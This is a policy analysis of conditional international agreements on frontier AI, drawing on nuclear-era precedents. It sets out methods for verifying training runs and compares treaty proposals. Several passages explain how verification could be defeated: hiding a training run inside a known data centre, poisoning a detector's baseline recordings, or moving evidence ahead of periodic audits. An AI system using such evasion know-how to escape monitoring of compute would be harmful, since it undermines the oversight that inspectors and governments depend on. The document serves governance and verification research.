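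Gorbachev's condition implied a threat to resume testing if the Americans did not stop. They kept testing, but he renewed the moratorium several times, until another American test in February 1987. The United States therefore lost nothing by ignoring him for a year and a half. His persistence eased some Western suspicion, and Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium helped to revive the talks that led to joint experiments on monitoring tests in 1988. A government whose condition has not been met has to weigh the trust it may win by continuing anyway against making its next threat harder to believe.

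On 27 September 1991, President George H.W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove others from ships, whatever Moscow did, and he listed matching steps for the Soviet Union to take. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2012) describes how American crews taxied their bombers away from the alert areas at 11 bases the next day. Gorbachev replied on 5 October with similar cuts and took 503 long-range missiles off alert. A later paper with the same title (Koch, 2018) reports that the American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994.

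Bush had briefed Gorbachev through a diplomat and then by telephone before he went on television. More importantly, both governments wanted the cuts. A failed coup in Moscow that August had made Washington worry about who controlled Soviet weapons, and a Soviet official estimated that the cuts would save his country about 11 billion roubles. Both countries had also largely finished modernizing their arsenals. The two states were therefore in the easier case from the example, where a visible first step can be enough. Gorbachev's earlier efforts also had some effect, since the National Security Archive (2016) points out that Bush took up ideas Gorbachev had proposed years before.

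The 1991 commitments on short-range nuclear weapons were made quickly, but they were not legally binding and had no means of verification, according to Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*. No treaty has limited these weapons since.

Bidgood and Revill find that a rival seems more likely to reciprocate a first step once both sides' weapons programmes have levelled off, though they caution that three cases cannot prove this. If they are right, frontier AI today is closer to 1985 than to 1991, because developers are still increasing the computing power of their largest training runs severalfold each year. A government can still take steps that would benefit it even if nobody followed, such as requiring its developers to protect model weights, and it can tell rivals about these steps privately before announcing them.

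### A trigger nobody can observe

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking for anything in return. The United States destroyed its stocks and invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted facility. These steps helped produce the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, but the treaty did not require routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly ran a very large weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged 20 years later.

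A country that had promised to stay disarmed only as long as the Soviet Union did could not have known that its condition was no longer met. The Soviet military, for its part, would not have believed the American assurances whatever Washington did to prove them, according to a Russian expert cited by Bidgood and Revill.

A promise to hold back a dangerous kind of training unless a rival starts it is hard to apply if the training takes place inside a closed laboratory, where other governments may not be able to see it. A cautious government might keep its promise long after the rival had started, while a government that wanted to escape its promise could cite rumours that the rival had done so. Until governments can reliably detect a breach, they would do better to use triggers that leave a public record, such as a ratification, a law in force or a published test result.

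### Drafting the condition

The precedents suggest five things to settle before anyone signs.

| Part | What the text should state | Where it worked | Where it was weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A visible fact, with a number and a date | Montreal's 11 ratifications and two-thirds of consumption | The EU's "comparable" and "appropriate" efforts |
| Judge | Who decides whether the trigger has occurred, and how quickly | Montreal's members, who could rule on a non-member's compliance | The EU's offer, which named no one |
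| Reward | What the others gain, and why that exceeds their costs | Montreal's fund for developing countries | The EU's extra cut, worth little to others |
| Penalty | What a breach costs, and who will impose it | Montreal's import bans | Gorbachev's implied threat to resume tests |
| Exit | When a state may suspend its promise, and what it will do regardless | The EU's unconditional 20% | The 1991 nuclear cuts, which either side could reverse |

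Suppose two governments each want the other to require a hacking test before a company releases a frontier model. They could agree that both laws will take effect 90 days after the second parliament passes its version. A panel with one evaluator from each country and one from a third country would have two weeks to decide whether a test met the agreed standard. Each country would accept the other's results, so developers would test only once. If one government stopped enforcing its law, the other would stop accepting its results. Either could withdraw with 60 days' notice but would have to keep sharing incident reports until then.

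The exit clause should allow for smaller responses than withdrawal. A government that suspects a breach could first ask for an explanation, then suspend recognition for one developer, and only later for all of them. This limits the damage from a false alarm. But it also gives a government that is cheating more time, so the steps need deadlines.

The reward and penalty in this agreement are both modest, since a developer that loses recognition only has to take a second test. That should be enough to keep governments following a rule that is easy to follow. It would not stop a government from breaking a limit on training if it expected a few months of unrestricted training to give it a decisive lead. To deter that, the partners would have to make something much more valuable, such as the supply of chips, conditional on compliance, and be ready to lose the sales themselves.

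## Checking whether other governments keep their side

Governments can easily verify a promise when keeping it leaves a public record, such as a new law or a ratification. Promises about what happens inside a data centre are much harder to check, because the other side can try to hide a breach. Three such promises matter especially for frontier AI: that developers will declare their large training runs, test models before release, and stop training during an agreed pause.

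### Who holds the evidence

The best evidence about a declared training run is in the developer's records, such as its code, its data and the copies of the model it saved during training. The company that owns the chips knows how many it supplied and for how long, and the electricity company knows how much power the site used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking into two tasks: confirming that declared computing was what the developer said it was, and confirming that nobody did any undeclared computing, in a known data centre or a hidden one. The second task is harder, because a developer that hides a run won't hand over its records.

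Testing before release is the easiest of the three promises to check. The tester can keep a hash of the model's weights, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. If the released model has the same hash, it is the one that was tested. Anyone can compare the hashes for an open-weight model, but for a closed model an inspector needs access to the developer's servers. A matching hash also doesn't show how thoroughly the tester examined the model.

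A pause on training new models leaves the least evidence, because data centres would keep serving customers and using power. Inspectors would have to confirm that none of the chips was training a new model, which requires knowing where nearly all the chips are. Switching the chips off would be much easier to check, but customers would lose service.

### Counting chips and watching buildings

An international register of advanced chips would list their owners and locations. None exists, but *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that one is feasible for new chips because so few companies can make them. Chips already sold are harder to find. The paper cites a count by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace most of the others, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted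 for.

The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would introduce a partial version of this checking for exported chips. It would require a way to detect whether chips have been diverted, such as audits or a signal from the chip. For example, a server at a known location could send the chip a message and time the reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, because nothing travels faster than light. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the US chip industry's association called the requirements potentially infeasible, but Nvidia representatives privately told one of the bill's sponsors that they could meet them. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December the last senator whose approval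 was needed agreed to attach three chip export bills, apparently including this one, to the annual defence bill.

The bill describes the audits only as "periodic". Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence before they arrive. The Commerce Department bureau that would enforce the rules has a small budget and outdated technology, according to IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. A chip's location also does not show what it is computing.

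Satellites already provide useful evidence about large sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in its public database, describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with computing power equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Researchers estimated that the site uses 170 megawatts of power, based largely on its cooling equipment. They judged that buildings were operating because satellite images showed details such as parked cars, water vapour above the cooling towers, and the coloured streaks that turning fans leave.

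Small data centres are much harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. A data centre a tenth of that size has cooling equipment like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and one a hundredth of that size fits in a 12-metre container. Power records have the same size limit, and a foreign government can see them only if the electricity company cooperates. If the owner deliberately hides the site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s would escape notice.

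### Checking what the chips compute

Inspectors inside a data centre could count the chips, follow the cables and question the staff. US officials make some visits abroad to check on exported goods, but no agreement lets foreign inspectors into AI data centres. Even if one did, inspectors couldn't tell what a chip was computing by looking at it.

One solution is to keep a record that inspectors can check later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that sits on the cables connecting a data centre to the outside world. It would send inspectors a hash of everything that passed through, while the operator kept the data. Inspectors could choose some hashes at random and have the operator re-run the matching computations in a secure facility. The operator could not substitute other data, because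 the hashes would not match.

If a fraction p of the records is false and the inspectors check k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With 3,200 checks, inspectors have a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsified 0.1% of the records, however much data the site handles. If the operator falsified only 0.01%, the chance falls to 27%. Re-running an AI computation doesn't always produce exactly the same output, so some falsified records could pass as normal variation. The device would make it hard to smuggle out the results of a secret run, but it would not stop the run. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

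Another approach measures the chips from outside. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He taught a detection program to recognize the chip's permitted work (answering queries and idling) and flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches of training, including training disguised in five different ways. It also caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among ordinary work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

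This is an impressive result, but the model was tiny by frontier standards and the operator did not adapt to the detector. At the same rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for alarms that many chips raise at once. An operator could also corrupt the recordings of permitted work used to set the alarm threshold. When Kimpson slipped 18 stretches of training in among the 340 used for this, the program completely missed one kind of disguised training, with no warning that it had stopped working.

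Devices built around the chips could in principle reveal the most. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that H100s already have counters for operations and power use, but an inspector would need to know that the operator had not tampered with the counters. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each chip in an enclosure with a second processor that can report on the chip's work or enforce rules. Opening the enclosure would erase the secret key used to sign the reports. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that the more effective mechanisms would take at least two years to develop. A cruder option is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data, since large training runs need much faster connections than answering queries does. This is probably possible with existing technology, but the limit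 would become less effective if methods of training across distant sites improved.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence services

People can reveal a hidden training run without new technology. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which Iran had not declared to inspectors. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The Paris Declaration promises whistleblowers confidential channels, but the promise does not cover the United States or China. Intelligence services can work without the other side's consent, although they often can't show their evidence to third countries without exposing a source.

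| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and data-centre registers | Who owns the chips and where they are | Private estimates in use; no international register | Chips already sold without a trace |
| Satellite images | Large sites and their growth | In use | Small or disguised sites |
| Power records | Heavy, steady electricity use | Records exist, but states do not share them for this purpose | Needs the electricity company's help |
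| On-site inspections | Chips, cables and inconsistent accounts | Limited use for exported goods | No agreed access to AI data centres |
| Hashed records, re-run in part | Whether declared computing was genuine | Designed | Inexact re-runs; needs a trusted facility |
| Current sensors | Whether a chip is training | Demonstrated on one chip | False alarms and corrupted recordings |
| Sealed processors around chips | Almost everything the chip does | Designed | Years of development; old chips lack them |
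| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Hidden sites and false declarations | In use for other purposes | Unpredictable |

Baker and colleagues recommend combining largely independent methods. If three methods each had a 30% chance of exposing a secret run and their failures were unrelated, the chance that at least one would expose it would be about 66%, well above the 25% that was enough in the simplest two-state example. But the run has to be exposed while the other side can still respond, and a report that arrives a year after the run has ended may be useless.

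### Could a government hide a run of 10²⁷ operations?

A run of 10²⁷ operations would be about twice as large as Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Suppose it lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and the chips achieve 40% of their top speed. The research firm SemiAnalysis gives Nvidia's GB300 a top speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second when it works with 16-bit numbers, so each chip would average 10¹⁵. The number of chips needed is:

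10²⁷ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 8.64 million) ≈ 116,000

Each GB300 uses 2.12 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, for a total of about 245 MW. Chips run faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit numbers, and although 8-bit numbers are less precise, they are good enough for much of training. A simple count of operations does not distinguish between the two. The table also includes Nvidia's newer Rubin chip, using Nvidia's figures of 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits, 17.5 × 10¹⁵ at 8 bits, and 40,000 chips in a 100 MW site.

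| Chip and precision | Chips for 100 days | Power | Chips for 270 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300, 16-bit | 116,000 | 245 MW | 43,000 | 91 MW |
| GB300, 8-bit | 58,000 | 123 MW | 21,000 | 45 MW |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 72,000 | 181 MW | 27,000 | 67 MW |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 17,000 | 41 MW | 6,100 | 15 MW |

The longer period is about nine months, after which Epoch AI expects a training run to stop making economic sense. Real sites could plausibly reach these totals. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) reports that Microsoft's Atlanta site could perform 23 GPT-4-sized runs each month at 16-bit precision. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, that site could complete 10²⁷ operations in a little over two months.

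Every version of the run in the table needs more than 10 MW, so satellites would probably find a site built for it unless the owner disguised it well. But the margin is shrinking as chips become more efficient. A 10 MW site that once held 10,000 H100s could now hold 4,000 Rubins, which do as much 8-bit work as 35,000 H100s. The Rubin site would need about 413 days for 10²⁷ operations, or 41 days for 10²⁶. Two 8 MW sites could finish the 10²⁷ run in nine months if their owner could train one model across both.

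American export controls may make secret Chinese runs easier to detect, because they stop Nvidia from selling Rubin chips to China. Judging by the Inner Mongolian site, Huawei's chips need about seven times as much power as Rubins for the same 8-bit work. Unless China used smuggled chips, a run that would take 41 MW with Rubins would take about 300 MW with Huawei's chips.

A government that wanted to cheat would probably not build a secret site, because it could use a known data centre and describe the training run as ordinary customer traffic. The site in Inner Mongolia could complete 10²⁷ operations in about a year at 16-bit precision, and a satellite image would look the same whatever the chips were doing. To detect this kind of cheating, inspectors would need the sensors and re-run records, which are much less ready for use than satellites.

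### What nuclear inspectors can count

Steven Koonin, a physicist and former US under secretary of energy, sees a more basic problem than missing equipment. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), he argues that nuclear inspection works, imperfectly, because a weapons programme needs large plants and scarce materials, whereas AI uses chips that companies sell commercially, methods that researchers publish, and models that anyone can copy in seconds. He writes that a determined developer needs only "a credit card and a cloud account". He adds that an agreement would restrain the wrong side, because democracies would comply openly while closed states could cheat undetected.

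He is right about smaller models, such as his example of one with 70 billion parameters. Training a model usually takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, so training his example on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Roughly 100 Rubins could perform these in 100 days, and no satellite would find them.

Koonin's argument is much weaker for the largest runs, which need tens of thousands of chips from a supply chain with only a few manufacturers. He also says that training such a model on rented computers looks the same as forecasting the weather. That is true from outside the building, but a sensor on the chip can often distinguish the two. Kimpson reports that an earlier study distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, though less reliably when the operator disguised the training.

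Nuclear technology has ordinary uses too, so inspectors keep count of the nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Operators of civil plants report how much material came in, went out and is left, and inspectors investigate if the figures don't add up. Inspectors also seal containers and wipe surfaces to check for traces of undeclared work.

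Chips are the closest equivalent to plutonium, since inspectors can count them and check their serial numbers. The computing done on them is harder to account for because it leaves no residue for inspectors to sample. Inspectors can't count finished models either. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a check of the inventory wouldn't reveal the theft as it could with plutonium. The computing needed for a dangerous model also keeps falling, while the plutonium needed for a bomb changes very little.

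Koonin would limit international agreements to narrow subjects such as AI-assisted design of biological weapons, with the screening of DNA orders as a model. That screening works because a laboratory has to order a physical product from a supplier. A ban on asking a model for a weapon design has no supplier to do the screening, and answering a question takes far less computing than training a model. Some of his narrow agreements might therefore be harder to verify than a limit on very large training runs.

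### When smaller runs are enough

Training keeps getting more efficient, so a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today may take 10²⁶ in about two years, which a 10 MW site could complete in six weeks. Governments could lower the threshold, but they would soon have to monitor thousands of ordinary data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 sites worldwide above 0.1 MW. They expect searching for hidden sites to fail before tracking new chips does.

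Governments could also try to limit the research that makes training more efficient. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests scanning users' requests and models' answers for forbidden research. Many companies already scan for other prohibited uses, so adding this one would be fairly simple. Proving to foreign inspectors that the scan missed nothing would be much harder, and people would object to having so much of their writing checked. For now, verifying large training runs looks like a temporary solution that would give governments some more years.

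### Access and secrets

Chatham House thinks China cannot accept inspectors having access to weights and training processes, and much of the recent technical work tries to avoid the need for it. Inspectors would instead receive hashes or readings of electric current, and the weights would stay with the developer. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) deliberately made pessimistic assumptions and still found that many agreements looked verifiable without speculative advances, although some would require major investment.

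These methods could still expose secrets. The facility that re-runs computations would have to hold real data and perhaps real models, which would make it an obvious target for spies. A sensor might reveal more than its designers intended. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the operator can see every signal sent to the inspectors, so it can check that only hashes leave the site, and neither side has to trust a processor the other built. But inspectors would have to monitor the building to make sure no other cables leave it, and a government that objects to foreigners near its laboratories may refuse that too.

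Chatham House thinks Washington lacks a reason to want an agreement, and no device can give it one, but its incentives could change. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodo makes hardware for this purpose, so it has an interest in the idea. Researchers in China are also taking part in the discussion. In November, American, British and Chinese experts jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which argues that verification could allow the two countries to agree on more.

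Baker and colleagues expect the technical methods to remain vulnerable to determined cheats until developers and governments have done much more work on them. They recommend pilot programmes and deliberate attempts to break the equipment. Two governments could begin with a small cluster that holds no secrets. One side would try to hide a training run on it while the other tried to find it, and then they would swap roles. Both would learn how far they could trust the equipment before a treaty depended on it, without having to show each other a frontier model.

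## Judging the proposals for conditional agreements on frontier AI

Researchers have drafted several conditional agreements on frontier AI, though no government has adopted one. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes that governments pause a model if official testers find it too dangerous. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) would reserve advanced chips for countries that accept international safeguards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a ban on large training runs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on a threat instead, arguing that states will sabotage any rival project that might give its owner lasting dominance.

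The table applies the five drafting tests from the discussion of conditional commitments.

| Proposal | Trigger | Judge | Reward | Penalty | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | A finding that a large model poses unacceptable risk | AI safety institutes | None stated | None stated for governments | None stated |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | A country fails to meet agreed safeguards | An international agency | Advanced chips | No new chips | None stated, but a country can regain access |
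| Superintelligence treaty (Scher and colleagues) | A training run above 10²⁴ operations, or other banned work | The United States and China, each with a veto | Chips under supervision | Sanctions, then sabotage or force | 12 months' notice, and surrender of AI chips |
| Deterrence by sabotage (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang) | A rival project that seems close to dominance | Each state for itself | Being left alone | Sabotage, or at worst an attack | None |

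### A pause when testers find danger

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would use a compute threshold to decide which models need close examination. AI safety institutes would set and revise the threshold. They would test each model above it at intervals during development, with access to the model's inner workings. If they found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make sure its development paused. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management, and cloud companies would report how much computing their customers used.

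Scholefield and colleagues left the threshold open, and their review of earlier proposals shows how hard it would be to agree on one. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development with a threshold of 10²¹ operations. Tolga Bilge proposed 10²³, Robert Trager and colleagues 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵. The highest is 10,000 times the lowest. By Belfield's figures, training OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 took about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations and cost roughly $50,000, so the lowest threshold would cover it.

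The review found more agreement about using compute as a first filter than about what should happen to models above the compute threshold. Some proposals would let a single international laboratory build models that nobody else may build, but Scholefield and colleagues would give such a laboratory no exemption. Earlier authors also disagreed about the burden of proof. Luca Righetti wanted tests that would clearly persuade policymakers of a danger, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps untrained people make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil wanted developers to prove that their models were safe, though they accepted that nobody can yet fully do so.

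The treaty's wording leaves this dispute unresolved. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but governments have to pause it only if the institutes determine that it does. For many frontier models, the institutes would probably be neither convinced of safety nor able to show a danger, and a final text would have to specify what happens then. Requiring a pause whenever the institutes are in doubt could stop most frontier development, but waiting until they can show a danger may mean pausing too late.

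The institutes would also need a voting rule. Suppose three of them test a model independently. Each has a 70% chance of recognizing a dangerous model and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm about a safe one.

| Votes needed for a pause | Chance of pausing a dangerous model | Chance of pausing a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 97% | 27% |
| Two of three | 78% | 3% |
| All three | 34% | 0.1% |

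Requiring two votes out of three is a weaker compromise than it looks, because institutes that share test methods will also share blind spots, so extra judges would help less than the table suggests. The institutes may also have unequal access to models. Scholefield and colleagues cite a warning that an institute might get deep access only to models developed in its own country and have to rely on other institutes' results for the rest. The American institute would then be the main judge of American models, although its government would have the most to lose from pausing them.

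China is outside the Network and has no single official institute, though the review mentions five Chinese bodies that do similar work. Scholefield and colleagues consider both the United States and China essential to the treaty, so governments would have to bring those bodies in or create a new panel.

Incentives are the treaty's weakest part. A pause would apply to one model at a time, so the leading developer might have to stop while its closest rival continued. The rival should fail the same test once its model is equally capable, but by then it would have caught up. The treaty does not compensate the leading developer's country or penalize a government that refuses to enforce a pause. The omission is strange because the review cites research that found treaties more effective when they dealt with trade or finance and had means of enforcement. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade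 and shared benefits the most promising incentives.

They accept that governments may not want such a treaty until people have seen concrete harm. They propose starting with incident reporting, security audits and customer checks by cloud companies, which would be useful without a treaty and might build support for one. These measures would also help the institutes as judges, because private companies hold most of the data on AI capabilities and failures (Chatham House, 2026).

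### Chips in return for safeguards

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, bases his plan on nuclear energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets and checks safeguards, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts nuclear exports to countries that do not meet them. He proposes four institutions:

- **Domestic regulation** would require developers to report large training runs in advance, and eventually to get approval for them.
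- **An International AI Agency** would bring national rules into line, check that countries follow them, and help share the benefits of AI.
- **A Secure Chips Agreement** would stop members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced chips to countries that failed the agency's safeguards.
- **An allied project**, led by the United States and run with private companies, would carry out frontier training runs and might eventually take over most of them.

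Together, the first three offer countries a clear exchange, in which they can buy chips if they regulate their developers but not if they offer developers a refuge from regulation. Losing access to chips also remains an effective penalty, because chips become outdated within a few years and a country cannot rely on a stockpile for long. Very few products would be affected, since Belfield estimates that only about one chip in 400,000 is advanced enough to matter.

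Unlike existing American controls on China, Belfield's agreement would make access to chips depend on compliance. The United States came close to trying this with other countries under the Biden administration's framework of January 2025, when some governments could have doubled their chip allowance by aligning their export controls and technology security with Washington's. The Trump administration then declined to enforce the framework, so a country that had changed its laws to qualify would have gained nothing. A new offer would need a guarantee that it would last beyond one presidency.

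Belfield answers three objections, including that controls encourage smuggling and foreign chip industries. He replies that existing controls already encourage both, that smuggling is small in scale, and that independent production is years or decades away. The last point was more convincing in 2024. Chinese-made chips have since taken a large share of their home market, although they remain much less efficient than Nvidia's best.

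He accepts the second objection more readily. Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agreement would divide countries into those allowed to have a powerful technology and those that are not, and buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent this. The agreement would be easier to defend if the importing countries helped write the safeguards.

The third objection is that the plan would antagonize China. He replies that it at least offers China a way out of the current controls. But elsewhere in the paper he expects the agency to consist of American allies and exclude China, partly because of fears of spying. If China cannot join, it will struggle to earn the chips. His reply works only if the agency certifies non-members and Washington accepts the result.

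Belfield compares the allied project with private and national projects on seven qualities and ranks it best on five, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. He argues that an adversary would fear it less than a purely American project, because having so many partners would make it hard for the United States to plan a surprise attack in secret. These rankings are his own judgements, and China might see little difference between a project the United States runs alone and one it runs with its allies.

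Belfield's timetable is slow. He expects his institutions to take years or decades, and the IAEA agreed its model inspection terms about 13 years after its founding. He also assumes that the best models will keep needing huge amounts of computing power. If training becomes efficient enough to avoid the most advanced chips, neither the plan's reward nor its penalty will work.

### A ban led by the United States and China

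Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They argue that even a 10% risk of extinction would justify stopping, possibly for decades.

The draft agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. By the paper's estimate, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so developers could keep using that model but could not train another on the same scale. The draft also restricts research that would make training more efficient, because developers could otherwise soon train dangerous models below a fixed threshold.

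Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10²² operations and five years to perform 10²⁴. Someone cheating with one unmonitored cluster would therefore make very slow progress, but someone who secretly linked a hundred such clusters could perform 10²⁴ operations in under three weeks.

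The trigger is precise, but either the United States or China could obstruct the process for judging whether it has been met. At first they would be the only members of the treaty's Executive Council, and each would have a veto. The council would have to agree unanimously before inspectors could visit a suspicious site, so each government could block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it. Copying that rule would require a larger council. The draft instead gives the two governments all of the technical body's information and encourages them to use their own intelligence services.

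The main reward is continued access to AI chips. Members could buy and use them under supervision, while exporters would normally refuse to supply outsiders. Penalties begin with sanctions and could escalate to cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres. To leave, a country would have to give 12 months' notice, hand over or disable its larger chip clusters, and accept that others might still attack if it resumed dangerous work. The exit terms are harsh because a country that left with its chips could start training at once. They could also deter a government from joining, since it might fear that a later council would keep the ban after the danger had passed, and raising the threshold would need both powers' consent.

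Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until the danger is clearer, because nobody can predict at what point in training a model will become dangerous. Once such a model exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as how developers train new ones, which is much harder. The draft focuses on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to speed up AI research much through use alone. That assumption has weakened since then, and by July 2026 leading figures from the major developers were asking for tools to control the pace of automated AI development.

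The draft could also give the state more power, because it involves tracking chips and interviewing researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because if a company succeeded in building superintelligence, between one and ten people might control it. This reply is most persuasive to readers who already expect superintelligence soon. Others may think the draft would reduce freedom for a benefit that may never come.

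They admit that the political will for the treaty does not exist, and describe a possible path to it in stages. The two governments would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In the second stage, they would set up secure lines between officials, make yearly confidential disclosures and give advance notice of large training runs. Limits on training would come later. The incident channel announced in September 2026 resembles the secure lines in the second stage. Advance notice would be a sensible next step even for governments that reject the ban, because it gives each side some warning without limiting what either may build.

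### Threats instead of promises

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They reason that no major power would wait while a rival built a system capable of dominating it. The threatened state could spy on the project, secretly corrupt a training run, attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and in the extreme case bomb the data centre. If both sides expect such a response, this should deter them from trying for dominance.

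This proposal needs very little trust and no treaty, so it avoids the objection that the United States and China will refuse to sign one. Its proponents think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

The trigger for sabotage is much less clear than the trigger in nuclear deterrence, where each side can usually see a missile launch. A state would have to judge from incomplete intelligence whether a rival was merely building a better model or was close to dominance. Suppose it puts the harm from being dominated at 100 and the harm from a war at 50, and thinks sabotage has a one-in-five chance of starting that war. The expected harm from sabotage is then 10, so if sabotage would reliably stop the project, the state should carry it out once it thinks the chance of domination is above 10%. A false report that raised its estimate from 5% to 15% would be enough to justify sabotage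 on this reasoning.

Under the proposal, governments would try to reduce this danger by making clear in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and allowing more transparency about what happens inside them. These measures would help, but they require some of the cooperation that the threat was supposed to replace. China and the United States have not publicly agreed on who would answer an ordinary incident alert, so they are poorly prepared to explain an act of sabotage.

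Sabotage may also cause only a delay. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, but in June 2025 both countries still thought it necessary to bomb Iranian nuclear sites. An AI developer can recover more easily if it keeps copies of its code and model weights elsewhere. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them.

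The superintelligence treaty contains a similar threat, with more rules for carrying it out. A member would normally have to try sanctions and other peaceful pressure before using sabotage or force. It would have to state publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate against a measured attack. Scher and colleagues made the threat explicit because they think a clear warning deters better. The rules might protect a small country from an attack on a false pretext, but a nuclear power seems unlikely to keep its promise not to retaliate after a rival had bombed its data centres.

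### What middle powers could start

Smaller countries could not easily carry out such threats, and all three draft agreements need the United States to take part. Some proposals would let other countries start first. In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Alex Amadori and colleagues argue that a coalition of middle powers could put economic pressure on countries outside it, and that this pressure would grow as more countries joined. Trager and colleagues, whose plan Scholefield and colleagues review, propose that an international organization certify countries that meet its standards. To be certified, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries.

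Belfield considers a bolder option, in which allies withhold their chips, talent and energy from a purely American project and build their own. He doubts they could sustain it, because East Asian countries depend on the United States for defence. He sees it mainly as a way for the allies to bargain for a place in the American project.

Supporters of the Call for Control could agree that every frontier model must pass an independent test before it is sold in their countries. This would be easier, because no member would have to cut off a supplier or build a frontier model. To avoid acting alone, members would start requiring the test only when they together produced a set share of world output.

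Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Germany, Kenya, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates are among the countries behind the Call. Together, these thirteen produce about 14% of world output at market exchange rates, based on the International Monetary Fund's estimates for 2025. Including the others would raise the figure.

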